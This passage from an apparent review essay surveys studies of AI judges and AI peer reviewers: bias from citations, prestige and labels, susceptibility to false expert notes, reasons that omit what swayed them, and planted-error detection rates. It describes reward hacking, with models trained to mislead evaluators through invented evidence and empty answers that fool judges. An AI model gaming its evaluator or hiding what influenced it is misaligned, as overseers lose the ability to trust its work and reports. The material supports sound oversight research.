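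Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that AI judges can be biased against answers with citations. They added invented citations to the better answer in some pairs and to the worse one in others. Most of their results concern typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and which cost about a thirty-seventh as much to run as an ordinary AI judge. A typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had the citation, and 41% when the better one did. Citations on the better answer also changed verdicts among the study's five ordinary AI judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

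The two studies, published in the same month, used very different citations, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Yin and colleagues worked citations into the answer to support a specific claim, while Lukassen and colleagues added theirs in brackets at the end, and some are absurd. One answer about the last step in a young bird's development comes with a quotation in which Nelson Mandela reflects on birds leaving the nest. The researchers point out that marking that answer down may be good judgement. The typed decision models marked down answers with implausible references, but they may not detect a plausible reference that misreports its source, which an unsound report is more likely to contain.

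### Labels, prestige and cautious wording

Labels giving an answer's source or date can change a judge's choice even when the answer itself stays the same. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o (2024) compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when a note attributed that answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels swapped. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42% of the time with the dates swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) showed a gap of 16 points on the date test. Many of the study's other differences are only 3 to 7 points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

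A judge that can't check an answer does well to prefer one labelled as an expert's, because experts are right more often than unknown sources. But anyone can add that label, and a judge that can see the whole work should need it less.

AI reviewers of whole papers also respond to prestige. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, both from 2025, on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Adding a sentence that said the paper came from a world-leading lab raised its score by an average of 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Adding one that said it came from a lesser-known institution lowered the score by 0.72, and both strong and weak papers lost points.

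Earlier models, from 2024 and early 2025, did much the same with economics papers. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 all rated papers higher with an MIT or Harvard affiliation than without any author details. The name of a leading male economist added 0.39 points to GPT-4o mini's rating on a six-point scale, more than the typical gap between papers from journals ranked 1 to 25 and those from journals ranked 51 to 75. Randomly generated names made no difference, so the effect came from the author's fame. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not favour famous authors. Human referees can be far more swayed by fame. In an experiment the paper describes, 23% of referees recommended rejecting a manuscript under a Nobel laureate's name, and 65% recommended rejecting it under an unknown co-author's name.

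A developer can deal with this kind of influence by removing the names, but cautious or confident wording is part of the paper itself. Wang and colleagues rewrote the key claims of their 100 papers in cautious, neutral and bold versions. The cautious versions lost 0.39 points on average, which the researchers interpret as a penalty for scientific humility. Gemini took 0.52 points off the cautious papers and only 0.10 off the bold ones, but GPT 5.1 took off almost the same for both (0.26 and 0.24), so it seems to have penalized any change in the strength of the original claims. Some loss of credit for caution may be fair, because a tentative claim is a smaller claim.

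These experiments on papers show that irrelevant information shifts scores by an amount that would matter for a paper near the pass mark. They don't show that a famous affiliation gets a paper with a fatal flaw accepted, because none of them planted an error or checked which papers were sound.

### Where judges hold firm

Favourable cues often raise AI judges' scores very little. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2024 and 2025 score answers from 1 to 10 with favourable or unfavourable cues added. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of 0.24 points for Llama 3.1-8B and by only 0.02 for GPT-4.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by between 0.36 and 0.94 points. Adding a plausible academic citation raised Llama 3.1-8B's scores by about 0.02 points on average over nine sets of questions. The strict prompt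 kept the judges' ordinary scores near 5.5, so the top of the scale doesn't explain the small increases.

On this evidence, judges lower scores for work that looks bad more than they raise scores for work that looks good. This difference doesn't matter when a judge compares two answers, because a penalty for the plain answer favors the polished one just as a bonus would. It matters more when a judge scores each report separately against a fixed pass mark, since clumsy presentation could make a sound report fail, while polish may do little to help an unsound one pass.

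Some older weaknesses have also nearly disappeared. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding, while all five newer judges mark it down. Their reactions to citations and emotional tone have not weakened, though. The tone result is harder to interpret, because an answer rewritten to sound angry or fearful may also be less clear, which would be a good reason to prefer the other one.

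Judges may respond mainly to apparent support for the specific claim they are evaluating, which would explain much of the disagreement between these studies. JUPE's empty explanations did not help wrong answers, and neither did most of the generic favourable cues that Xu and colleagues tried. Plausible explanations did help, as did invented sources for a particular false claim. GPT-4o's response to the word "expert" doesn't fit this pattern, but GPT-4o is an old model. If the pattern holds, newer judges ignore superficial cues but can still be persuaded by a bad argument, which is the more serious failing in an overseer. The idea needs a direct test, because the studies used different models and tasks, and those differences could also have produced the pattern.

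It also matters whether the judge can check the work. A judge can check a maths solution line by line, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 97.6% of the time when the wrong solution was the well-formatted one. To catch an invented study, a judge needs to be able to search for it.

### Do judges admit what swayed them?

Marioriyad and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash give a short reason with every verdict, and neither model ever mentioned a label. Both wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness, even in the tests where swapping the labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points. The prompt asked why the chosen response was better, so a remark about its date might have seemed out of place. Still, someone auditing the judges by reading their reasons would have concluded that the labels made no difference.

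Researchers can detect a cue's influence without relying on the judge's account of itself, either by comparing matched pairs or by looking inside the model. Xu and colleagues recorded the hidden state of three open-weight judges, which is the long list of numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Adding a cue to an answer shifted these numbers in a consistent direction that was partly different for each type of cue. For three unfavourable cues, the researchers then shifted the hidden state in the cue's direction themselves while the model judged an unaltered answer, and the score moved as if the cue had been there. Shifting it the opposite way on an answer that did contain the cue brought the score back near its original value. A shift of the same size in a random direction had less than a tenth of the effect.

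A predictor built from the hidden state could also identify when Llama 3.1-8B would mark an answer down because of a cue. On three sets of questions not used to build it, the predictor ranked a case of unfair marking above a fair one 82% of the time (50% would be chance), compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. So the hidden state contains information about a coming mistake that a reader of the text would probably miss.

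This method is promising as a warning system, but not yet for catching unsound work. The predictor is built to find unfairly low scores, while an overseer worried about polished errors needs to find unfairly high ones. The judges were also small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which outside users of proprietary models don't have. The researchers also caution that steering a score along some direction doesn't prove that the judge normally arrives at its scores that way.

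### Training a model against a judge that can be impressed

All the explanations and citations so far came from models that were not trained on the judge's verdicts. When those verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning, training can reinforce anything besides correctness that makes the judge more likely to approve an answer, even if nobody intends to deceive it.

The best-known demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used human judges. It trained small models of the time to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to reflect human approval. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points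 for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned, for instance, to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that were harder to read. People with more time might have done better, but an overseer with many reports to check is likely to be short of time too.

A model in training can exploit an AI judge more crudely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the judge had a correct reference answer to compare with each response. The model still stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge marked correct. The researchers largely fixed this by training a judge on examples of such empty answers. In JUPE, by contrast, empty explanations did not help wrong answers on average. But training can exploit even an uncommon weakness,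 because the model makes many attempts and can learn to repeat a response that only occasionally fools one judge.

The JUPE figures suggest how much reward a model might gain by justifying a wrong answer instead of correcting it. Suppose a model receives 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. With the open-weight judge Qwen3-VL-8B, a wrong answer without an explanation would receive 0.59 on average. Correcting the answer would raise this to 0.79, while leaving it wrong and adding a plain justification would raise it to 0.82. Averaged across the 14 judges, the corresponding figures are 0.58, 0.77 and 0.70, so correcting the answer would still earn more reward, but adding a justification would raise the reward by about two thirds as much.

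Once every attempt comes with an explanation, having one is no longer an advantage. The average judge would then score right answers 0.17 higher than wrong ones, compared with 0.19 when no attempt has an explanation. Training would therefore still favour correct answers, though slightly less strongly, unless the model also learned which explanations work best on its particular judge. Cai and colleagues did not train any models, but they found that judges disagreed almost completely about which persuasion techniques were most effective. This is somewhat reassuring for developers, because an argument tuned to one judge may fail on another.

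Lukassen and colleagues found that two kinds of judge, with different makers and very different outputs, mostly changed their verdicts on the same prompts. A second judge may therefore share many of the first one's weaknesses. The researchers also point out that a cue can raise a judge's score without changing its verdict. The typical typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of prompts with citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone or a change of order. A test that counts only changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but a model trained on the probability would earn more reward from each one.

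Wen and colleagues detected the problem by comparing approval with correctness, and developers can do the same during training if they keep a set of tasks with known answers. If the judge's scores keep rising while the share of correct answers stays flat, the model is learning to produce work that the judge approves, whether or not it is correct. For work without known answers, developers can plant errors in some of the model's recent outputs and measure the judge's correct rejection rate again as training continues. A judge that rejected 80% of unsound reports before training may reject far fewer after the model has had thousands of attempts to learn what the judge approves.

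## Whether AI judges go easier on conclusions they expect

Mahoney's referees rated the same method higher when it produced the results they wanted. Nobody seems to have repeated his experiment with AI referees. A search of preprint archives, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no study that had them review the same method paired with opposite results, with an error to find. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from experiments on several kinds of conclusion that an AI judge might favor.

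A model might favour the tutoring report for at least four reasons. It may have learned in training that tutoring usually works. The prompt may hint at a verdict, for example by mentioning that an earlier reviewer approved the report. The user may say that they hope to expand the programme. Or the model itself, or a similar one, may have written the report. A model could respond to any one of these and ignore the rest. The first, a belief learned in training, is closest to what Mahoney tested, but researchers have studied hints much more thoroughly, probably because hints are easy to add to a prompt.

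### A false note from an expert

In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested how hints affect judges that could check the facts for themselves. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database, sorting files, researching a question on the web or fixing a software bug. They could read everything the agent had done, run code, query the database and open the files. Separate checking programs gave the researchers the right verdicts.

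Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then assessed the same work three more times with a false note in its instructions that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the researchers wrote that a domain expert had reviewed it and was confident that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed the work, they wrote that the expert had found all the requirements met.

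| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |

Opus went from being the most accurate judge without the note to the least accurate with it. Opus's accuracy would have fallen to 47.0% if the note had appeared only where Opus was right. All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, perhaps because the evidence for the wrong ones was weaker, so they were not simply obeying the note.

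Some deference to an expert is reasonable, since these judges were wrong about a quarter of the time and a real expert might well do better. Deference is harder to defend when the judge has already checked the answer itself. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 customer records correctly but still failed the work, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

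The two Claude judges usually went wrong by reaching the right conclusion and then overriding it. A panel of three models compared each judge's work with and without the note, and classified 75% of Opus's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet's this way. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because Opus was on the panel and had the casting vote. The open-weight judges more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early. The Claude judges' correct verdicts were overturned slightly more often when their investigations took more steps, possibly because hard tasks take longer and leave more room for doubt.

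Notes that vouch for bad work are the most relevant to whether judges catch unsound conclusions. These notes led judges to pass between 5% and 36% of the work they had correctly failed, depending on the type of task. Notes that condemned good work had a larger effect on four of the five sets of tasks. On web research, for example, they overturned 53% of correct passes, while favourable notes overturned 14% of correct failures. The exception was software bugs, where unfavourable notes overturned 21% of correct passes and favourable notes overturned 36% of correct failures.

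One of the favourable notes made the judge act somewhat like Mahoney's sympathetic referees. An agent had to analyse a database of 300,024 employees, but it made up a table of 12 and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge found the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note vouching for the work, the judge made 11 checks instead of 30, remarked that the agent seemed to have created its own data, called this a minor concern and gave the work 95. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a judge plays down a flaw it has seen.

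In a separate test, the wording of a note made a large difference to which types of error Sonnet marked as present in failed work. Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the types it had otherwise left unmarked when the note asserted that the work contained the listed errors, but only 22% to 24% when the note asked it to check for them. It is therefore better to phrase an earlier reviewer's concerns as questions when passing them to an AI judge.

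When warned that earlier verdicts might be unreliable, Sonnet overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%. It also corrected fewer wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%, so a developer who expects mostly accurate notes might be better off without the warning. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what the false note would look like, and a more general one might have less effect.

### What the user seems to want

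Brown and colleagues also tried a much weaker note, in which someone admitted to only skimming the work but thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note. A judge that can check the work should rarely change its verdict on such weak evidence. The note resembles a user's passing opinion, but it expresses a belief that the work is faulty, which is different from a hope that it is.

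Instructions about how critical to be can also change scores. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers and found that its ratings were highly sensitive to the reviewing stance in the prompt. A user who asks for a harsh review should get one, but it would be a fault if the model were harsher on a report only because the user disliked its conclusion.

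Motivated reasoning is when people handle evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they want. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American political studies with ten models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same information and questions that people had received, and compared the models' average answers with people's average answers across all the conditions.

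The models did not follow the human pattern. The highest correlation in any study was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, and several were near zero or negative. Many models declined to answer, and only three gave enough answers in all four studies to be compared with people. The models' opinions were also less closely tied to their own ratings of the arguments than people's were. In one study this link was 0.90 for people and at most 0.66 for the models.

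This is weak evidence that models are free of motivated reasoning. A model without a party has no loyalty to justify, so the original manipulation may have had nothing to trigger. Adding demographic details in one study did not produce the human pattern either. The models were mostly small or old, and they gave opinions on policies instead of judging whether evidence supported a conclusion. A model with strong biases that differ from people's would also show a low correlation with human answers.

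*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models didn't share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. They leaned towards answering "no" in English, even when "no" meant agreeing. *AMEL* (2026) found that conversations full of earlier "no" answers pushed models' judgements towards "no", while conversations full of "yes" answers had no equivalent effect. On most tasks, Brown and colleagues' judges were also easier to turn against good work than in favour of bad work. These results suggest that an AI judge won't necessarily err by being too agreeable.

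### Papers written by models

AI reviewers can be generous to AI-written papers. For *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1, which had also generated the ideas for the AI papers, then played the reviewers, the authors responding to reviews and the editor. It accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were close, at 6.21 and 5.94, but the pass mark of 6 lay between them.

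The model that wrote the AI papers predicted the experimental results instead of running the experiments, which would have taken too long. The reviewer accepted more than three quarters of these papers, although their evidence did not exist. A human referee who saw only the text might also have missed this.

Li and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 pairs of papers in which the AI reviewer most strongly favoured the AI paper over the human one. People preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3% of the time. Those percentages would fit 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, which is too few to show that people preferred the human papers, but the result suggests that they did not share the AI reviewer's strong preference for the AI papers.

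The preference seems to be at least partly about style. When a model reworded 40% of the text in the human papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 also favoured the DeepSeek papers, so the preference isn't limited to reviewers from the same model family as the author. The reviewers seem to be favouring polished writing more than their own model's conclusions.

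*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that stating that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference to a paper's ratings, but naming an AI as the author lowered them for every reviewer tested. The reviewers in Li and colleagues' study may therefore have rewarded a style that they would have marked down if told that an AI wrote it.

Newer judges also show little favouritism towards models from their own company. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges of about 450 records of model behaviour. Claude scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than others, but the researchers found no meaningful bias towards its own family when they compared its scores with the other two judges' scores. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested judges from seven companies on answers about corporate controversies and found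 no significant partiality towards their own company's models.

Brown and colleagues raise one possible exception. Sonnet was harder than Opus to talk out of correct verdicts on two sets of tasks that Sonnet itself had carried out, which could be self-preference. But Sonnet was also harder to sway on the other three sets, so a general resistance to persuasion explains the result just as well.

### High scores for nearly everything

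A judge can be lenient without favouring conclusions it agrees with. If it accepts 90% of unsound reports whatever they conclude, it is a poor overseer but has no preference. A judge that accepts 30% of unsound reports whose conclusions it agrees with, and 10% of other unsound reports, does have a preference, even though it accepts far fewer unsound reports overall. In the terms used earlier, the first judge has a low criterion overall, while the second has a lower criterion for conclusions it agrees with than for others.

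Most of the evidence of overly positive AI reviews concerns general leniency. Fichtl and colleagues found that three models scored ICLR papers well above the human average. Human reviewers had scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Qwen, while Llama scored the rejected papers very slightly higher. Qwen and Llama, the two open-weight models, scored almost every paper generously, so any preference they had would be hard to detect.

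An AI reviewer can match the human acceptance rate and still disagree with humans about which papers to accept. *All Accept No Reject* (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts. GPT-5 and o3 accepted roughly 67%, about as many as the human reviewers had, while the others accepted more than 98%. All six did very poorly at matching the human decisions on individual papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) suggests that scores may be inflated because its AI reviewers didn't examine the papers properly. They missed errors and described figures they hadn't been given.

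Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini inflated ratings mostly for papers that people had rated low, and came closer to human ratings for better papers. This is particularly worrying for an overseer, but it doesn't show that the model favors agreeable findings. It may give weak papers too much credit because it misses their faults, regardless of what they conclude.

Researchers can't easily distinguish the two kinds of leniency using ordinary conference papers, because most of them report that a new method works. A reviewer that favors positive results and one that is lenient toward every paper would both give them high scores. To tell the reviewers apart, researchers need equally sound papers reporting that a method failed.

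### What the model already believes

AI judges may favor positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* points out that models learn from a literature that leaves out many failures, and cites a study of publicly funded American experiments in which researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. A model trained on what remains may overestimate how often treatments work, though the paper does not test this.

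*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested whether models revise a belief when they should. It used invented words so models could not rely on knowledge of the real world. For example, a model might be told that zibbits usually fly and that Tavo is a zibbit, conclude that Tavo flies, and then be told that Tavo belongs to a flightless kind. After each new fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion still held and, in some conversations, whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it.

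The researchers took cases in which the model already accepted a conclusion, and compared its accuracy after it saw facts that supported the conclusion and after it saw facts that defeated it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, on two types of reasoning. In 17 of 19 comparisons, the models were significantly more accurate after supporting facts. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, 94 percentage points on one type of reasoning, where it gave up a defeated conclusion only 3.5% of the time. Its gap on the other type was 25 points.

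Extended thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to 1 on the type of reasoning where GPT-5.1 did worst. But it doesn't reliably reduce the gap, since GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering and still had a 67-point gap on the same type of reasoning.

These gaps show that models were slow to change their answers, but not why. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one, giving a gap of 100 points. Because every comparison started from a "yes", a general tendency to answer "yes" would have the same effect. Either fault would matter in a reviewer that forms a view from the abstract and then reaches a table that contradicts it, but neither would show that the reviewer prefers some conclusions to others.

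Some models also kept a conclusion after recognising that a fact counted against it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing the right answer without giving it. The model may instead have given the fact too little weight, treating it as a mere doubt. The two answers would then be consistent, since people often say that a claim has been weakened and go on believing it.

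Models seem to respond much more to evidence when they can answer with a probability. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, real biological hypotheses and a series of related experimental results. On average, every model raised the probability it gave a hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones. The models tended to change their probabilities too much.

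The two newer models' probabilities were also too low overall, the opposite of what a simple bias towards positive findings would produce. However, the researchers had arranged for half the hypotheses to be true, and a model that didn't know this could reasonably have assumed that fewer were. They also asked the models whether each hypothesis was true, whereas Mahoney's referees went wrong in judging whether an experiment was well done.

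The closest thing to an unwelcome conclusion in these studies is a human-written paper about bias, risk or the limits of a technique. Li and colleagues found that the AI reviewer gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts, and that a few never passed even after five revisions. They call this an aversion to critical statements. But these papers differed from the others in topic and perhaps in quality, and human reviewers had given the ones that never passed only about 5 out of 10. Reversing the findings of a single paper would be a much better test.

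Dycke and Gurevych compared matched versions of papers to test whether AI reviewers notice damaged reasoning, but not whether they notice it less when they agree with the conclusion. Brown and colleagues kept the work the same and changed a claim about its quality. Their results show that a hint can override evidence the judge has already found, but not what a judge does when the only hint is the conclusion itself.

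An AI version of Mahoney's experiment might or might not find the same bias. His referees belonged to one side of a dispute, whereas a model has usually been trained on work from both sides and may not favor either. But where the literature mostly supports one side, every copy of the model will have learned from that same literature, so an editor can't balance one copy with another that favors the other side.

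## How well AI reviewers find errors planted in papers

If an AI reviewer accepts an unsound paper, the simplest explanation is that it missed the error. Researchers have tested for this by planting errors in papers, as medical journals did with human referees. The results look contradictory. In 2025, twelve AI reviewers showed no measurable reaction to broken reasoning, but in 2026 the best systems found about 70% of planted errors.

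### Reviews that stayed the same when the reasoning broke

Dycke and Gurevych's test comes closest to measuring whether a reviewer notices an unsupported conclusion. They treat the reasoning in an empirical paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, the paper's claimed contribution. In the tutoring report, the method is the comparison of pupils' scores, the result is an average gain of 2 points, the conclusion is that scores rose under the programme, and the finding is that tutoring works. A reader needs outside knowledge to judge the method but can check the rest of the chain using the paper alone.

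A language model then broke the chain in one of three places. It broke a finding by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing cause and effect, or removing a condition that limited the claim. It broke a conclusion by adding a result the authors had never obtained, such as "an even greater improvement of 7%" in a paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy. It broke a result by weakening or reversing it so that the conclusion no longer followed, for example by changing 0.907 to 0.807 in a table.

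For comparison, the researchers also made harmless edits. They switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. They produced 391 damaged versions and 540 harmless ones from 133 accepted AI papers.

The researchers gave all 931 versions to twelve AI reviewers. Nine were general models of the time, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with either a short prompt or a conference's guidelines. The others were a team of cooperating agents and two models trained on peer reviews. The researchers compared each review with the same reviewer's review of the original paper. A reviewer that detected the damage should have made more comments about soundness, written a smaller share of positive statements and given a lower score, and these changes should have been larger than those after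 harmless edits. None of the twelve showed a significant difference on any of these measures.

The artificial reviewer always mentioned the flaw and lowered the paper's score, which shows how large a reaction could have been. Its reviews shifted by 1.70 standard deviations, measured against the variation that harmless edits cause, while those of the most responsive real reviewer shifted by 0.13.

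The experiment shows that real reviewers do not usually react to broken reasoning, but they may still have noticed some of the flaws. With this many versions, a shift smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation could easily go undetected. A reviewer that behaved like the artificial one in one review out of ten, and ignored the flaw in the other nine, would shift by about 0.17 standard deviations.

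Harmless edits to a paper, such as changes to its spelling or layout, could also change much of the criticism it received. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of an original paper with reviews of its edited versions, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. This variation made it hard to tell when a reviewer was reacting to a real flaw.

### Later tests with higher detection rates

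*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors when asked for them directly. A model planted one error in each of 713 machine learning papers accepted at ICML 2025, invalidating a key claim. Five models from 2025 then each listed up to ten passages they thought contained errors, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, including the planted error in 39.1% of its lists. The other models ranged from 19.8% to 35.2%.

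The researchers deliberately made this test hard. They discarded an error if the model that wrote it could find it again in a fresh conversation. Only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote and 32% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote passed all the checks. GPT-5 would presumably find more than 39.1% of errors not selected for difficulty.

More worryingly, GPT-5 listed the planted error first in only 9.0% of papers, even though each error undermined one of the paper's main claims.

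Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics, and ran the strongest models on 24 of them. A comment counted as a detection only if it quoted the damaged passage and explained what was wrong with it. The best system was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, which goes through a paper passage by passage. It caught 71.6% of the errors, compared with 59.8% when the same model reviewed the whole paper in a single request.

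| Kind of error | Example | One request | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence of an effect | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | Dropping a condition that a theorem needs | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | Assuming in a proof what it is meant to prove | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local slip in mathematics | Turning a plus sign into a minus | 45.8% | 47.3% |
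| All | | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The first example is almost exactly the tutoring report's mistake, since that report's result also has a p-value of about 0.20, so the 85.2% is encouraging for reports of that kind. It makes sense that reading passage by passage did little to help catch local slips, because a reader can catch a wrong sign without context from elsewhere in the paper.

The figures for faulty reasoning are less clear. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 36.8% to 68.4%, but its detailed results show a rise from 60.0% to 70.0% for GPT-5.5, and from 38.1% to 54.4% for four smaller models across all 74 papers. The GPT-5.5 percentages and their intervals are consistent with about 20 errors in two papers, so the gain may be only two more errors found. The researchers planted this kind of error only in proofs, so the result is weak evidence of whether a reviewer notices a bad inference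 from data. The experimental errors are a better guide to that.

The best system's overall detection rate of 71.6% may be too low, partly because the models ran without their reasoning modes. Also, when one of the researchers checked 40 planted errors, only 33 were clearly errors, while five were ambiguous and two were not errors. If a similar share of all the planted errors were clear ones, and the best system caught none of the others, it caught about 87% of the clear errors. The rate may instead be too high if the test favours mistakes that language models easily detect, which is possible because one language model wrote the errors and another filtered them.

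In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Current models found nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how one paper's main outcome was calculated. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort then caught 71 of the 100 errors. Two paid review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, caught 57 and 30.

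Newer models did not always catch more planted errors. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, while the older Opus 4.6 caught 59. Litvak warns against reading much into small gaps, and Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments (227 against 310), which gave it fewer chances to catch an error.

Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. One paper, for example, had its preregistration details removed, along with its statement that the authors had reported every measure. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many outcomes and reported only the ones that worked. Nothing left in the text is false, so a reviewer can spot the gap only by knowing what ought to be there. This weakness matters because authors with something to hide are more likely to leave it out than to contradict themselves.

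Litvak used a model to match the systems' comments to the planted errors and only spot-checked its decisions, so the exact counts are uncertain. The finding about omissions is more reliable, because the model would have to have misjudged all eleven systems, from several developers, on the same seven errors for it to be wrong.

### What pooling adds and what it costs

Different models miss somewhat different errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, and adding the two paid services raised the total to 93.

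These gains are useful but much smaller than they would be if the models made unrelated mistakes. In that case, given their separate detection rates, Nguyen and colleagues' six models would together have missed fewer than 1% of the errors, but they missed 16.7%. Some of those may not have been real errors, since 7 of the 40 that the researchers checked were doubtful. Current models tend to miss the same remaining errors, so adding another similar model is unlikely to catch many of them.

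It is less clear whether running one model several times helps. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors. But GPT-5 later found 30.9% of the FLAWS errors that it had planted itself and missed during selection. More lenient scoring the second time may partly explain this, and the model also read a PDF instead of the source text.

Pooling also produces many more comments to read. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper. The eleven systems in the results made 3,641 in total, including duplicates. Together they found 22 more errors than GPT-5.5 alone but made seven times as many comments, although most of the gain came from the first few systems added.

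Nobody knows how many of those comments were correct, because neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues measured false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues did, by also running their reviewers on clean copies. Users of a public version of Nguyen and colleagues' tool, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model classified 38.5% of the disliked comments as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial complaints. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these shares may not be typical.

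False alarms matter even more if the pool has to decide whether to reject a paper. If six reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound papers independently, and one objection is enough to reject a paper, the pool would reject 47% of sound papers. Their mistakes probably overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the pool would still reject more sound papers than any single reviewer. A pool is therefore better suited to finding problems for someone to check than to deciding on its own.

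### Why the 2025 and 2026 results can both be right

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) later took 115 of the papers in which Dycke and Gurevych had planted errors and counted how often a review mentioned the planted error among the paper's weaknesses. Three review systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, mentioned it in 15% to 21% of papers. Older systems, which were small models trained on human reviews, mentioned it in 2% to 5%. The best result was 27%, from a small model that Fang and colleagues had trained to keep a running log of claims, open questions and evidence.

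The table compares this test with the others, including one in which Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers accepted at AAAI-25 to test the AAAI-26 review system.

| Study | Strongest models | Output | What counted | Best single system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dycke and Gurevych | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 | Full review | Change in comments, tone or score | No significant change |
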